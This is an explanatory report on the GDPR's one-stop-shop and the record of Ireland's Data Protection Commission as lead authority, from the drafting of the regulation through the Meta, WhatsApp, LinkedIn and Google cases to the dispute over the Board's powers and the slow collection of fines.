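# The GDPR's one-stop-shop, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

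## How the one-stop-shop was designed and why the largest cases went to Ireland, 2012 to 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the handling of personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and independent data protection authorities in the member states enforce it. Because large online companies handle data about people in every EU country, the law sets up a one-stop-shop, in which the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the case and the other authorities comment on its draft decision. For Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and others, the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Critics have for years accused the DPC of being slow and lenient, and Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste (2025), in *El papel de la Data Protection Commission de Irlanda*, warn that the EU's newer AI Act could repeat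 the weaknesses of the one-stop-shop.

### From one directive to one lead authority

Before the GDPR, the EU's data protection rules were in a 1995 directive, which took effect through national legislation. Each authority applied its own country's version, so a multinational could face parallel proceedings in several states (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining one-stop-shop*). The directive set no detailed requirements for the authorities to coordinate. Italy, while it chaired the Council (where national governments negotiate EU laws), described the consequences in a note to the other governments (Council of the European Union, 2014, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). A company with offices in several countries dealt with several authorities, which might disagree. A person who complained at home often won a measure of limited effect and had to complain again in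 other countries to get more. If a company had only one EU establishment, only the authority there could decide, however many people the company affected in other countries.

The European Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012. SCL's *EU Data Protection Reform* reproduces the promise to business that an organisation would deal with a single national authority, in the country of its main establishment. Individuals could still turn to their own authority. Technology companies had lobbied for the single-authority rule, according to the Benton Institute's *EU data protection rules hit by surprise legal objection*.

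In the original model, the lead authority alone would have decided on every measure, including penalties. The main concern, according to an October 2013 note from the Council of the European Union, was "proximity", meaning that people needed to be able to get a decision from an authority close to them. Ministers still backed the one-stop-shop principle that month and asked for a single, fast decision.

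Two months later the Council's own lawyers opposed the plan. In their opinion, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), they argued that it would simplify matters for companies but do the opposite for everyone else. A complainant would face a local authority that could only forward the complaint, a foreign authority with sole power to act on it, and foreign courts if that authority refused. JD Supra (2013) reported another objection from the same debate, that the rule would encourage "forum shopping", with companies choosing their country for its regulator. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, still saw value in the principle. EDPS (2014) wrote that businesses should ideally have one point of contact instead of potentially 28.

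The lawyers' alternative was to give binding powers to the planned European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities would sit. In one version, the Board would act only after the authorities had failed to agree. In a bolder version, the complainant's local authority would draft the measures and send the case straight to the Board, with no lead authority.

Governments settled on something close to the cautious version. The lead authority still investigated and drafted the decision, but the other authorities gained a right to object, and the Board gained the power to settle disputes. An objection only moves the dispute to the Board, so Italy overstated the change when it said in its note that each authority had a "veto power". Italy also predicted that a cooperative culture and peer pressure would make disputes rare. Judged by the number of disputes, that prediction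 has held up. Rijo counts 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, with 572 final decisions and no binding dispute rulings from the Board. However, the disputes that did arise included the main cases against Meta and WhatsApp.

Ministers agreed their position on these chapters on 13 March 2015 (Latvian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Data protection*, 2015), and the GDPR became law in April 2016.

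### Who leads, and who has no leader

The GDPR defines a "controller" as whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. Under Article 4(16), a controller's main establishment is the place of its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU establishments makes those decisions and has the power to have them implemented. In that case, the other establishment is the main one.

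Under Article 4(23), processing is cross-border if it takes place in the context of establishments in more than one member state. It is also cross-border if the company has a single establishment but the processing substantially affects people in more than one member state, or is likely to. Article 56(1) gives the lead on cross-border processing to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only establishment. The company then answers only to that authority, which Article 56(6) calls its "sole interlocutor".

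Under Article 4(22), an authority is "concerned" if the company has an establishment on its territory, if the processing substantially affects or is likely to substantially affect residents there, or if the authority has received a complaint. For a social network, that means practically every authority in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under Article 56(2) and (3), an authority may handle a case that concerns only its own country, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over.

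A company with no establishment in the EU can still fall under the GDPR, because Article 3(2) covers firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. But under Article 56, a company has a lead authority only if it has an establishment in the EU, so every data protection authority can pursue such a company separately on its own territory. Rijo notes that appointing a legal representative in the EU does not change this.

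In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion that the one-stop-shop applies only if an establishment in the EU or EEA takes the decisions about processing and can have them implemented. The Data Protection Commission cites this opinion in *In the matter of LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company* (2024). On the Board's reading, a company that ran a sales office in Dublin but took all such decisions in California would have no lead authority.

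### From complaint to final decision

Article 60 sets out the usual procedure for a case. A person may complain to the authority in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority if that is in another country. The lead authority investigates, and may ask the other concerned authorities for help or invite them to take part in a joint operation. It must send them relevant information and a draft decision "without delay", but the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for either.

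Once the draft arrives, the concerned authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". Article 4(24) sets a fairly high bar for one. The objecting authority must dispute whether an infringement exists or whether the proposed action complies with the GDPR, and must clearly show how significant the risks are that the draft poses to people's rights. What happens next depends on the response:

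- If nobody objects, the law treats all the authorities as agreeing, and the draft binds them.
- If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
- If it rejects an objection, on the merits or as not relevant and reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the Board.

EDPB (2020) guidelines describe agreement between the authorities as the ultimate goal of the procedure and add that talks often produce it early. Once they agree, the lead authority adopts the decision and notifies the company, which must comply across all its EU establishments. If they reject a complaint, however, the authority that received it adopts the rejection. Italy's note explained that this lets the complainant go to court at home.

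Under Article 65, the Board must rule whenever the lead authority declines to follow an objection (EDPB, 2021). Its binding decision covers the matters that the objections raise, in particular whether there is an infringement. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members, and it can extend this by another month for a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks and needs only a simple majority, with the chair's vote deciding a tie. The lead authority must base its final decision on the Board's ruling and adopt it within one month of receiving the ruling. It can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the ruling. The Board also settles disagreements about where a company has its main establishment.

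Article 66 allows a concerned authority, in exceptional circumstances, to bypass the procedure and impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can make the same request when the lead authority has failed to act in an urgent situation.

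### Why the companies were in Dublin

The largest cases went to Ireland because Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter had already put their European headquarters there. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste attribute that choice mainly to Ireland's corporate tax rate of 12.5 per cent, one of the lowest in the EU, and its tax incentives for research and development. The use of English in Ireland also helped.

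Companies may also have come for a mild privacy regulator, and Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste note that firms can seek out permissive jurisdictions. The Data Protection Commissioner, the DPC's predecessor, had wide powers to investigate but could not impose heavy penalties, and relied on alternatives such as amicable settlement. Its budget in 2017 was €7.5 million, against €17 million for the French authority. This shows that companies could have sought lenient regulation in Ireland, but not that they came for that reason. The timing also suggests that the GDPR itself was not what attracted them, since LinkedIn, for example, has had permanent premises in Dublin since 2010, two years before the Commission proposed the one-stop-shop.

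The GDPR gave the regulator responsible for companies at those addresses a much larger job. On 25 May 2018 the new DPC took over from the old office. It could fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and it took the lead in cases that concerned users across the continent.

### An uncontested case: LinkedIn

Three days later, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net lodged a complaint against LinkedIn with the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 8,540 people. The complaint concerned the company's use of members' data for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising. The CNIL considered Ireland's DPC to be LinkedIn's lead authority and sent it the complaint. The DPC opened an inquiry on 20 August 2018.

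The DPC first had to establish that it was the right authority. Its decision relies on LinkedIn's privacy policy, which named the Irish subsidiary as controller for users in Europe, and on the company's account that a committee of the Irish board issued instructions to the American parent, which acted only as a processor of the data. The DPC accepted this, and no other authority disputed it. Much of the evidence for who regulates a company thus comes from the company's own documents. The question has been harder to settle in other cases. Helen Dixon, Ireland's former commissioner, told a conference that companies' status under the GDPR, including their main establishment, had been in dispute "in almost every big case", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026).

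Two years on, the DPC was still gathering facts. Dougan (2020) reported in *Avancement de votre plainte*, a letter from the DPC to the complainant, that the inquiry remained open and that the DPC would soon send LinkedIn more questions. LinkedIn received a preliminary draft on 25 April 2023. That year its owner, Microsoft, told investors to expect a fine of nearly €400 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Irish DPC issues €310m fine to LinkedIn Ireland* (2024). The other authorities received their draft on 11 July 2024.

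The case then moved quickly. The Italian, French and Bavarian authorities sent comments within the four weeks, and none objected. The DPC adopted its decision on 22 October 2024. It found that LinkedIn had no valid legal basis for the processing at issue because the consent it had obtained was defective, its contract with members did not justify the advertising, and members' rights outweighed the company's interests. The DPC also found that LinkedIn had treated members unfairly and informed them poorly. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced fines totalling €310 million, a reprimand and an order to comply.

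The case took almost six years and five months from complaint to decision. The stage in which other authorities could formally object and the DPC then finished its text took a little over three months.

### Where a case can stall

Those proportions follow from the rules. Nearly every deadline in Articles 60 and 65 starts only after a draft exists. Together, these deadlines come to about five months, including a revised draft and the slowest permitted vote in the Board. That total excludes the time the lead authority takes to consider objections before it refers them, the only step after the draft for which Article 60 sets no limit.

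Until the lead authority submits a draft decision, its only obligation on timing is to act "without delay". Other authorities can object only to a draft decision, so a French or German authority that thinks an Irish inquiry is too slow or too narrow cannot bring that dispute to the Board before the draft exists. Meanwhile, the lead authority decides what to investigate and when to stop. The Council lawyers' bolder plan would have avoided this particular problem, because the complainant's authority would have written the draft.

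The GDPR requires a fair procedure and a hearing for anyone a measure would harm, but for the stage before the draft decision, it left the conduct of hearings, access to the file and deadlines largely to national law. Giving LinkedIn a preliminary draft, more than fourteen months before the other authorities got theirs, was one way of meeting the duty to hear the company. Dixon said the lack of detailed common procedures led to disputes "at every single step" of the early cases. The Commission proposed common rules only in July 2023, according to the Council of the European Union (2025), and the resulting deadlines apply from April 2027.

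Authorities frustrated by delay have some ways to press the lead authority. Under Article 61 they can demand information from it, and if none comes within a month they may adopt a provisional measure in their own country, with urgency presumed. But a report on the inquiry's progress counts as an answer, so the lead authority can prevent this by continuing to reply. Otherwise, they must show urgency under Article 66, which is hard for advertising practices that have gone on for years. The Court of Justice held in 2021, in a case between Facebook and the Belgian authority, that an authority other than the lead may go to court itself, but only in specific circumstances such as the urgency procedure.

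## The Meta cases and the disputes between regulators, 2018 to 2026

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Vienna-based campaign group noyb filed complaints against Facebook for an Austrian user and against Instagram for a Belgian user. A third complaint, for a German user, concerned WhatsApp. noyb's best-known member, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, had already spent years in litigation with Facebook. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to the DPC because Facebook Ireland, later renamed Meta Platforms Ireland, has its headquarters in Dublin. Ten other authorities objected to the DPC's drafts in the Facebook and Instagram cases, whereas none had objected in the LinkedIn case. Meta kept showing the disputed advertising until late 2023.

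### Consent or contract

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of six legal bases. One is consent, which the person must be free to refuse. Another is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with that person. noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023) gives the example of an online shop that passes a customer's address to the postal service.

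Meta had relied on consent for personalised advertising, and it switched to contract as its legal basis when the GDPR took effect. According to the final Facebook decision, Data Protection Commission (2022), users in April 2018 saw a series of notices that ended with new terms of service and a button to accept them. Anyone who refused could download their data and delete their account. In Meta's view, clicking the button made a contract for a personalised service that included personalised advertising. noyb called the click "forced consent", which is invalid. It added that a contract, if there was one, could justify only a narrow range of processing, such as keeping friends lists and photo albums.

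Helen Dixon, then Ireland's sole data protection commissioner, wrote in the decision that the facts were "simple and not in dispute" and that only the legal assessment remained.

### More than three years to a draft

The DPC still did not send the other authorities a draft on Facebook until 6 October 2021. The EDPB's *Verbindlicher Beschluss 3/2022* (2022), the German text of its binding decision on Facebook, gives the chronology. The Austrian authority forwarded the complaint within five days, and the DPC opened its inquiry on 20 August 2018. An investigator then wrote a report, both sides commented on it, and the decision-making stage began in April 2020. Almost thirteen months later, in May 2021, Meta and noyb received a preliminary draft.

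Some of this time went on arguments about what the case covered. Meta said the complaint concerned only processing based on consent, but also that it did not rely on consent for the processing at issue. noyb wanted the DPC to establish every processing operation and the legal basis for each. Dixon refused because she thought such an open-ended inquiry would be unworkable. noyb also argued that Austrian procedural law applied alongside Irish law because the complainant had filed in Austria, and it sued the Austrian authority over the point. The DPC replied that it had no power to apply another country's administrative law.

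noyb also accused the DPC of bias. In a covering letter, Meta had mentioned ten meetings with the DPC before the new terms took effect, and noyb concluded that the regulator had helped to work out the arrangement it was now judging. The DPC answered that it had consulted with Meta as it does with many organisations, had given "high level feedback" and had approved nothing. Meta's letter states only that the meetings covered many of the same issues and that its approach had not materially changed since. That is evidence of close contact, but it does not show that the DPC approved the terms.

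In the draft, the DPC found that Meta had failed to tell users clearly which legal basis it relied on for each use of their data. On the main question, it accepted that Meta could in principle rely on a contract. It proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for the lack of transparency, according to the National Law Review's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity* (2021). A similar draft on Instagram followed on 1 April 2022, with a maximum fine of €23 million.

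### What the Board changed

Ten national authorities objected to each draft, out of the 47 that could have. Germany's regional and federal authorities counted as one of the ten. Austria, Germany, Finland, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden objected in both cases. Poland and Portugal also objected in the Facebook case, and Spain and Hungary in the Instagram case. Finland later withdrew its Facebook objection for procedural reasons.

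Their main objection was that a social network does not need personalised advertising to perform its contract with users. The Data Protection Commission disagrees in its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, arguing that Facebook and Instagram are personalised services that feature personalised advertising, and that this is central to the bargain users accept.

The disagreement was about who decides what a contract is for. If the company decides, it can make almost any processing "necessary" by writing it into the terms. European data protection authorities had written in a 2014 opinion that a mention in the small print does not make processing necessary. The Board issued guidelines on the same legal basis in 2019. The DPC's draft thus went against a position that most of its peers already held, and the Board overruled it on 5 December 2022. The Board decided that advertising based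 on users' behaviour was not a core element of either service, and that Meta therefore had no valid legal basis for it.

The Board told the DPC to record that infringement and to give Meta three months to comply. At Italy's request, it added a finding that Meta had treated users unfairly. It also struck out the DPC's conclusion that Meta did not have to rely on consent, because the DPC had never examined whether Meta processed sensitive data, for which the GDPR has stricter rules. The Board ordered a new investigation into this.

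The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) also ordered higher fines. In a passage that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reproduces, the Board noted that Meta generated €36 million in turnover in about four and a half hours in 2020. The company could absorb a fine of that size as a cost of doing business. The DPC raised the fines to €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023). The final fines also cover the lack of a legal basis and take the unfairness into account, so the increase does not come only from a harsher view of the same breach.

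In *Binding Decision 4/2022* (2022), on Instagram, the EDPB rejected Sweden's claim that Meta had broken the law intentionally, though it called the company seriously negligent. Germany and Norway had asked for specific measures, including a ban on processing data for behavioural advertising. The EDPB held that those parts of their objections did not meet the GDPR's standard for a reasoned objection.

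### From the fines to a change in practice

The DPC adopted its final decisions on 31 December 2022, and the fines became public on 4 January 2023. The Board's order required Meta to comply with Article 6 but did not prescribe consent, although noyb announced that Meta would now have to offer users a yes-or-no choice. In April 2023 Meta moved the advertising to another of the six bases, "legitimate interests", which allows processing without consent unless the user's interests or rights outweigh the company's.

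Other authorities had limited power to stop this themselves. The Court of Justice had defined that power in June 2021 in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19). The Belgian authority had gone to court in 2015 to stop Facebook tracking people in Belgium through cookies, plug-ins and pixels on other websites. Facebook argued that under the GDPR only the Irish authority could now bring such a case. The Court ruled that other authorities could sue only in exceptional cases, such as urgent ones, and only if they followed the cooperation procedures. The company did not need to have an establishment in their country. For conduct before 25 May 2018, the Belgian authority could continue under the old directive. Companies thus kept most of the protection of having a single lead authority. The ruling did little to speed up ordinary cases, since an authority that wanted to act sooner still had to fit its case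 into one of the exceptions.

In July 2023 Norway's authority used the exception for urgent cases to impose a temporary ban on this advertising in Norway unless users consented. It then asked the Board for a measure covering the whole European Economic Area. The Board agreed, and its urgent decision, announced on 1 November, required Ireland to ban behavioural advertising based on either contract or legitimate interests, as the New Straits Times (2023) reported. According to The Star's *EU squeezes Meta on personal data use for targeting ads* (2023), Meta had told the Board that it planned to ask for consent. In November the company began asking users either to pay for a version without advertising or to consent to the use of their data.

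Nearly five and a half years passed between the complaint and that change, the last ten months of them after the DPC's final decision. The change counts as compliance only if the new choice was lawful, and whether people can consent freely when they have to pay to refuse soon became a separate dispute.

### WhatsApp and the transfers to the United States

Two other Meta cases reached the Board and moved faster. The first began in December 2018, when the DPC opened an inquiry on its own initiative into whether WhatsApp properly informed users, and non-users whose data it held, about its processing. The DPC sent out its draft just before Christmas 2020, and eight authorities objected. In July 2021, as Foo reported for Reuters, the Board gave the DPC one month to issue its decision. The Board had found infringements of some GDPR provisions and required changes to the DPC's planned measures,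 including the fines. The DPC had proposed fines of €30 million to €50 million, but on 20 August 2021 it imposed €225 million.

The second case concerned Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States. In July 2020 the Court of Justice identified risks to people's rights in such transfers, and Meta continued them under revised contract clauses and extra safeguards. The DPC opened an inquiry in August 2020. In a draft decision of 6 July 2022, it found the transfers unlawful and proposed to suspend them (Data Protection Commission, 2023). None of the 47 authorities disagreed with either point, but four objected because the draft contained no fine, and two of those also wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent.

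The DPC thought that anything beyond suspending the transfers would be disproportionate. The Board overruled it on 13 April 2023 and required a fine for past transfers. The DPC set the fine at €1.2 billion, and Meta also had to stop unlawfully processing and storing in the US the data it had already transferred. Even without these measures, the DPC's draft was not lenient, because a suspension could have disrupted Facebook's European business more than a fine.

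The table gives the highest fine that the DPC proposed in each draft decision, the final fine, and the time before and after the draft. The time before the draft is counted from the complaint in the first two cases and from the opening of the DPC's inquiry in the other two.

| Case | Start to draft | Draft to final decision | Highest draft fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertising | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 3 months | €36 million | €210 million |
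| Instagram advertising | 3 years 10 months | 9 months | €23 million | €180 million |
| WhatsApp transparency | 2 years | 8 months | €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook transfers to the US | 1 year 10 months | 10 months | None | €1.2 billion |

The last row understates how long the issue had been open, because Schrems first complained about these transfers in 2013, under the old directive. It also includes months when the DPC could not proceed because Ireland's High Court had halted the inquiry until 20 May 2021 while legal challenges were pending.

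### Delay before and after the draft

In all four cases, most of the time passed before the DPC gave the other authorities a draft they could object to. In the case on Facebook's advertising, this stage took 40 of the 55 months. Disputes between the regulators therefore cannot explain most of the delay, although the DPC may have drafted more carefully because a dispute was possible.

The dispute over Facebook was still slow, and much of the time passed before the case reached the Board. The objections arrived by 3 November 2021. The DPC answered them in late January 2022, and by 17 February six authorities had confirmed they stood by theirs. The DPC did not invite Meta to comment on the material for the Board until 3 June, and it referred the case on 25 July, more than nine months after the draft. For Instagram, the same steps took a little over four months.

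The Board also added delay. Under its own rules, its deadline starts only when the file is complete. It received the Instagram dispute on 11 August 2022, declared the file complete on 5 October and decided exactly two months later. In late September its secretariat was still asking for correspondence about the scope of the inquiry. According to the EDPB, the DPC declined to send it, saying that the Board already had enough material and should not rely on documents that had never formed part of an allegation against Meta.

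### Whether the Board can order an investigation

The DPC carried out the Board's instructions on findings and fines but rejected its order for new investigations. In the DPC's view, the Board does not supervise national authorities as a court might, and cannot tell an independent regulator to begin an "open-ended and speculative investigation". In February 2023 the DPC asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the parts of the Board's decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that ordered new investigations. Digital Policy Alert dates one of the three actions to 24 February.

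At the 2024 hearing, the DPC's lawyer, Brian Kennelly, argued that such orders would erode the one-stop-shop. He suggested that the lead authority would keep little of its leading role if other authorities could use the Board to make it rework every part of an inquiry, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC challenges EDPB authority to order new Meta probes* (2024).

The General Court dismissed all three actions on 29 January 2025, in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025) (T-70/23, T-84/23 and T-111/23). The judges had "no doubt" that the Board could order further investigation. They said it may do so only where it has clearly identified a shortcoming in the lead authority's analysis, a limit quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the court found no breach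 of national authorities' independence.

The DPC had not investigated Meta's handling of sensitive data, partly because noyb had produced no evidence that Meta processed such data on the basis of the contract. Without an investigation, the Board could not decide the point either. If the Board had no power to order more work, a lead authority could put an issue beyond the Board's reach by not investigating it. The DPC's objection still has some merit, because an order that comes after the draft can send part of a case back to the start after four years. The parties had also spent almost two years litigating over whether the DPC had to investigate, while the question about Meta's conduct remained unresolved.

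The DPC could appeal on points of law only, to the Court of Justice, within two months. McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* noted that commentators outside the case had also questioned the Board's reading of its powers.

### Companies against the Board

WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision behind its €225 million fine, but in December 2022 the General Court dismissed the action without considering its merits. It regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step and told WhatsApp to challenge the DPC's final decision in a national court. But the DPC had no discretion on the points that the Board had settled, and an Irish court cannot annul a decision of an EU body. It can only refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice.

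The Court of Justice reversed this on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (C-97/23 P). *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) holds that a binding decision sets out the Board's definitive position and leaves the national authorities no freedom to change the result. The decision therefore directly concerns the company, which may challenge it before the EU courts. The judges sent the case back to the General Court to consider whether WhatsApp broke the law, a question the EU courts had still not decided nearly four and a half years after the fine.

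The ruling clearly strengthens companies' rights, but its effect on speed is less certain. Although a direct action avoids going through a national court first, a company may now have to litigate against the Board in Luxembourg and the DPC in Dublin at the same time. Companies also have a reason to sue promptly, since under settled EU case law a party that clearly could have brought a direct action and did not may lose the right to contest the decision later. LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026) predicts that the ruling will allow similar appeals by Meta and TikTok to proceed. More litigation would add to an existing backlog. According to Business Recorder, companies have brought lengthy challenges against all but two of the DPC's completed investigations into large technology firms.

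Companies can also go to court before the DPC decides a case. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook had not given him access to his data in an internal data warehouse called Hive. The DPC eventually sent Meta a preliminary draft with fines of up to €430 million and an order affecting its general practice on access requests. Meta asked Ireland's High Court to stop the process, arguing that the regulator had improperly turned one person's complaint into an inquiry covering the whole European Economic Area. Ms Justice Siobhán Phelan rejected the challenge in May 2026, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reported. She found that a single complaint can raise systemic issues and that the DPC may impose general measures in response. The case was still at the preliminary draft stage eight years after the complaint.

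## What critics blamed, how the Irish regulator replied and what was reformed, 2020 to 2026

By 2021 the pace of the Irish cases had itself become a subject of dispute. Critics blamed a lack of resources or a lack of will. The DPC and its defenders pointed to the workload, missing procedural rules and companies that fight every decision in court. These explanations apply to different parts of a case. An appeal, for instance, can explain why a company has not paid a fine, but not why the decision took six years.

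### The 98 per cent figure

The best-known criticism came in 2021 from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, which reported that 98 per cent of the DPC's major cross-border cases were unresolved. According to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*, the ICCL counted 164 cases of European significance that the DPC was leading in May 2021. The DPC had produced four draft decisions in the GDPR's first three years. The ICCL apparently treated a case as unresolved if it had no draft, since 160 of 164 is 98 per cent. Spain's authority had produced 41 drafts with a smaller budget and fewer staff.

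Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, called the statistics inaccurate. He said the DPC had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other authorities since May 2018 and had resolved over 600 of them. This does not refute the ICCL's figure, because Doyle was counting resolved complaints, and many complaints end without a draft decision, for example when a company sends someone a copy of their data after the DPC intervenes. A regulator can settle hundreds of these while making little progress on whether Facebook's advertising is lawful. The comparison with Spain is also limited, because the number of drafts does not show how large or contested the cases were.

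By the end of 2025 the DPC had concluded 1,519 of the 1,927 cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority, or 79 per cent, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Of the 208 it concluded that year, 163 ended in an amicable settlement. The DPC also adopted seven final decisions in cross-border cases in 2025. Six dealt with individual complaints and imposed no fine, and the seventh fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of users' data to China. At the end of the year, 53 cross-border inquiries were open.

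The DPC's output has clearly risen since the ICCL's count. In 2025 alone, it submitted 88 provisional decisions under the procedure it shares with the other authorities. That total includes both individual complaints and large inquiries, so it does not show how much faster the largest cases are moving.

### Money, staff and golf clubs

The ICCL itself partly blamed funding. It found that the DPC had been short of money for years and still lacked the structure and staff for its caseload, even though it had become the fifth best-funded authority. Doyle replied that no authority could have every technical skill in-house. He said the DPC had just arranged to use five outside companies under a framework worth more than €2 million.

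The DPC's budget has grown almost fourfold since 2017, to €29.12 million in 2025, when it had 295 staff. New cases have increased too, rising by 45 per cent in 2025 to 16,160, including requests for advice. The DPC says many people now use AI tools to write their complaints. In 2025, 3,385 cases entered its formal complaint process and 2,569 left it, so the backlog increased.

Much of this work has nothing to do with large technology companies. At a conference in May 2026, Helen Dixon, the former commissioner, described neighbours who complain about each other's security cameras and golf club members who seek camera footage in disputes over scores. She said an authority works through an "endless list of complaints" in the order they arrive because the GDPR sets no enforcement priorities (Law Society of Ireland). The DPC's figures partly support her account. Requests for access to personal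 data are the subject of 42 per cent of its GDPR complaints, and it finds that most of these arise from problems such as workplace conflicts, disputes about money or poor customer service.

Dixon's account probably understates the DPC's freedom to set priorities. The GDPR requires an authority to investigate a complaint only "to the extent appropriate", which leaves some room to assign more staff to cases that affect millions of people. A lack of resources is a plausible reason for slow work in the first years, when the DPC was still growing, but a weaker one for an inquiry that opened in 2020 and ended in 2026.

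### Whether the DPC was unwilling

noyb's accusation was more serious. It argued that the DPC was too close to the companies it regulates, and it cited the ten meetings with Meta before the 2018 change of terms. Johnny Ryan of the ICCL wrote to the European Commission and asked it to act against regulators that undermine the GDPR. The criticism revived in autumn 2025, when the Irish government made Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, the DPC's third commissioner. noyb and the ICCL both objected.

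The DPC does not seem to protect the industry in court. In 2025 Meta persuaded Ireland's High Court to pause one of its appeals until the EU courts had ruled in a WhatsApp case. The DPC challenged this, and in May the Court of Appeal decided that Meta's case should go ahead. The DPC also opposed TikTok's attempt to delay the order on transfers to China. noyb had sued the DPC for allegedly failing to investigate parts of its complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In January 2025 noyb withdrew the case and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs, so no judge ruled on the accusation.

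The DPC does spend a lot of time talking to companies. It recorded 498 supervisory contacts with the multinational technology sector in 2025, about 40 per cent of its total. Of the 352 that directly concerned technology companies, the DPC initiated 57 per cent. It regards these contacts as prevention, because it can ask for changes before a product reaches users. But outsiders see little of the process and cannot easily tell whether the DPC asked for enough.

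The evidence supports a narrower criticism than noyb's. In the Meta advertising cases, the DPC interpreted the law more favourably to the company than most of its peers, and it proposed much lower fines than the Board thought necessary. Neither fact shows that the DPC was acting for Meta, and its proposal to suspend Facebook's data transfers to the United States counts against that idea.

### Billions in fines, millions paid

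The DPC has imposed more than half of all GDPR fines by value. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), its fines came to about €4.5 billion by September 2026, but companies and public bodies had paid barely €20 million, or less than half of one per cent.

The main reason is that Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 requires the DPC to ask a court to confirm each fine before it can collect the money. Ireland's constitution reserves the administration of justice to the courts, so it is legally delicate for a regulator to impose large penalties on its own authority. If nobody objects, confirmation is a formality, but it can still take months. In June 2025 the DPC fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body, €125,000 for poor data security. A court confirmed the fine in December, and it was the only one the DPC collected that year.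 Fines go to the Irish state, so the DPC gains nothing from collecting them.

A company that appeals does not have to pay until the appeal is over, and appeals have been slow to start. LinkedIn challenged its €310 million fine in November 2024. Before the High Court could consider whether LinkedIn had broken the law, it had to decide what kind of appeal the 2018 Act allows, including whether a company may introduce evidence and arguments that it never put to the DPC. The court heard three days of argument on these preliminary points in December 2025 and had not ruled by the end of the year. If companies may introduce new evidence, judges could end up repeating parts of an investigation that had already taken years.

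Appeals can also delay changes to a company's practices. In April 2025 the DPC told TikTok to bring its handling of European users' data in China into line with the GDPR within six months or stop the transfers. TikTok said this would force it to relocate thousands of staff and cost billions of dollars. In November the High Court suspended the orders until it could hear TikTok's appeal, on condition that TikTok gave users more information about the transfers and pursued the appeal promptly. The DPC appealed against the suspension, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

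The DPC cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending, so unpaid fines are poor evidence that it is lenient. They still weaken the deterrent, because a company that expects to pay in five or ten years, if at all, has less reason to change a profitable practice now.

### Google's location data

The Google location case is a useful test of these explanations because it involved a large company, began early and ended recently. Consumer organisations, including the European umbrella group BEUC, complained as far back as 2018 about how Google tracked people's locations, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The DPC opened an inquiry on its own initiative in February 2020 and announced its decision on 21 September 2026.

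The inquiry covered three features. Web & App Activity records what account holders do on Google's services, including where they are. Location History keeps a map of where a user's devices have been, even when the user is not using Google. Location Accuracy helps Android phones work out their position more precisely than satellite signals alone allow. The Data Protection Commission (2026) found that Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly in both Web & App Activity and Location History, and had kept that data too long. Google could not show that it had complied with the rules in Location Accuracy, and it had failed to inform people properly about all three features. Doyle said people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to target advertising or infer their interests.

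The DPC imposed fines totalling €403 million on Google and gave it six months to comply. But the decision concerns what Google did between 25 May 2018 and 4 February 2020. Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* reports Google's statement that the fine related to "historical policies" it had revised at various points since 2019. Any protection users gained in the meantime came from Google's own changes, perhaps made under pressure from the inquiry, and not from an order. By 9 November Google was challenging the fine (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)).

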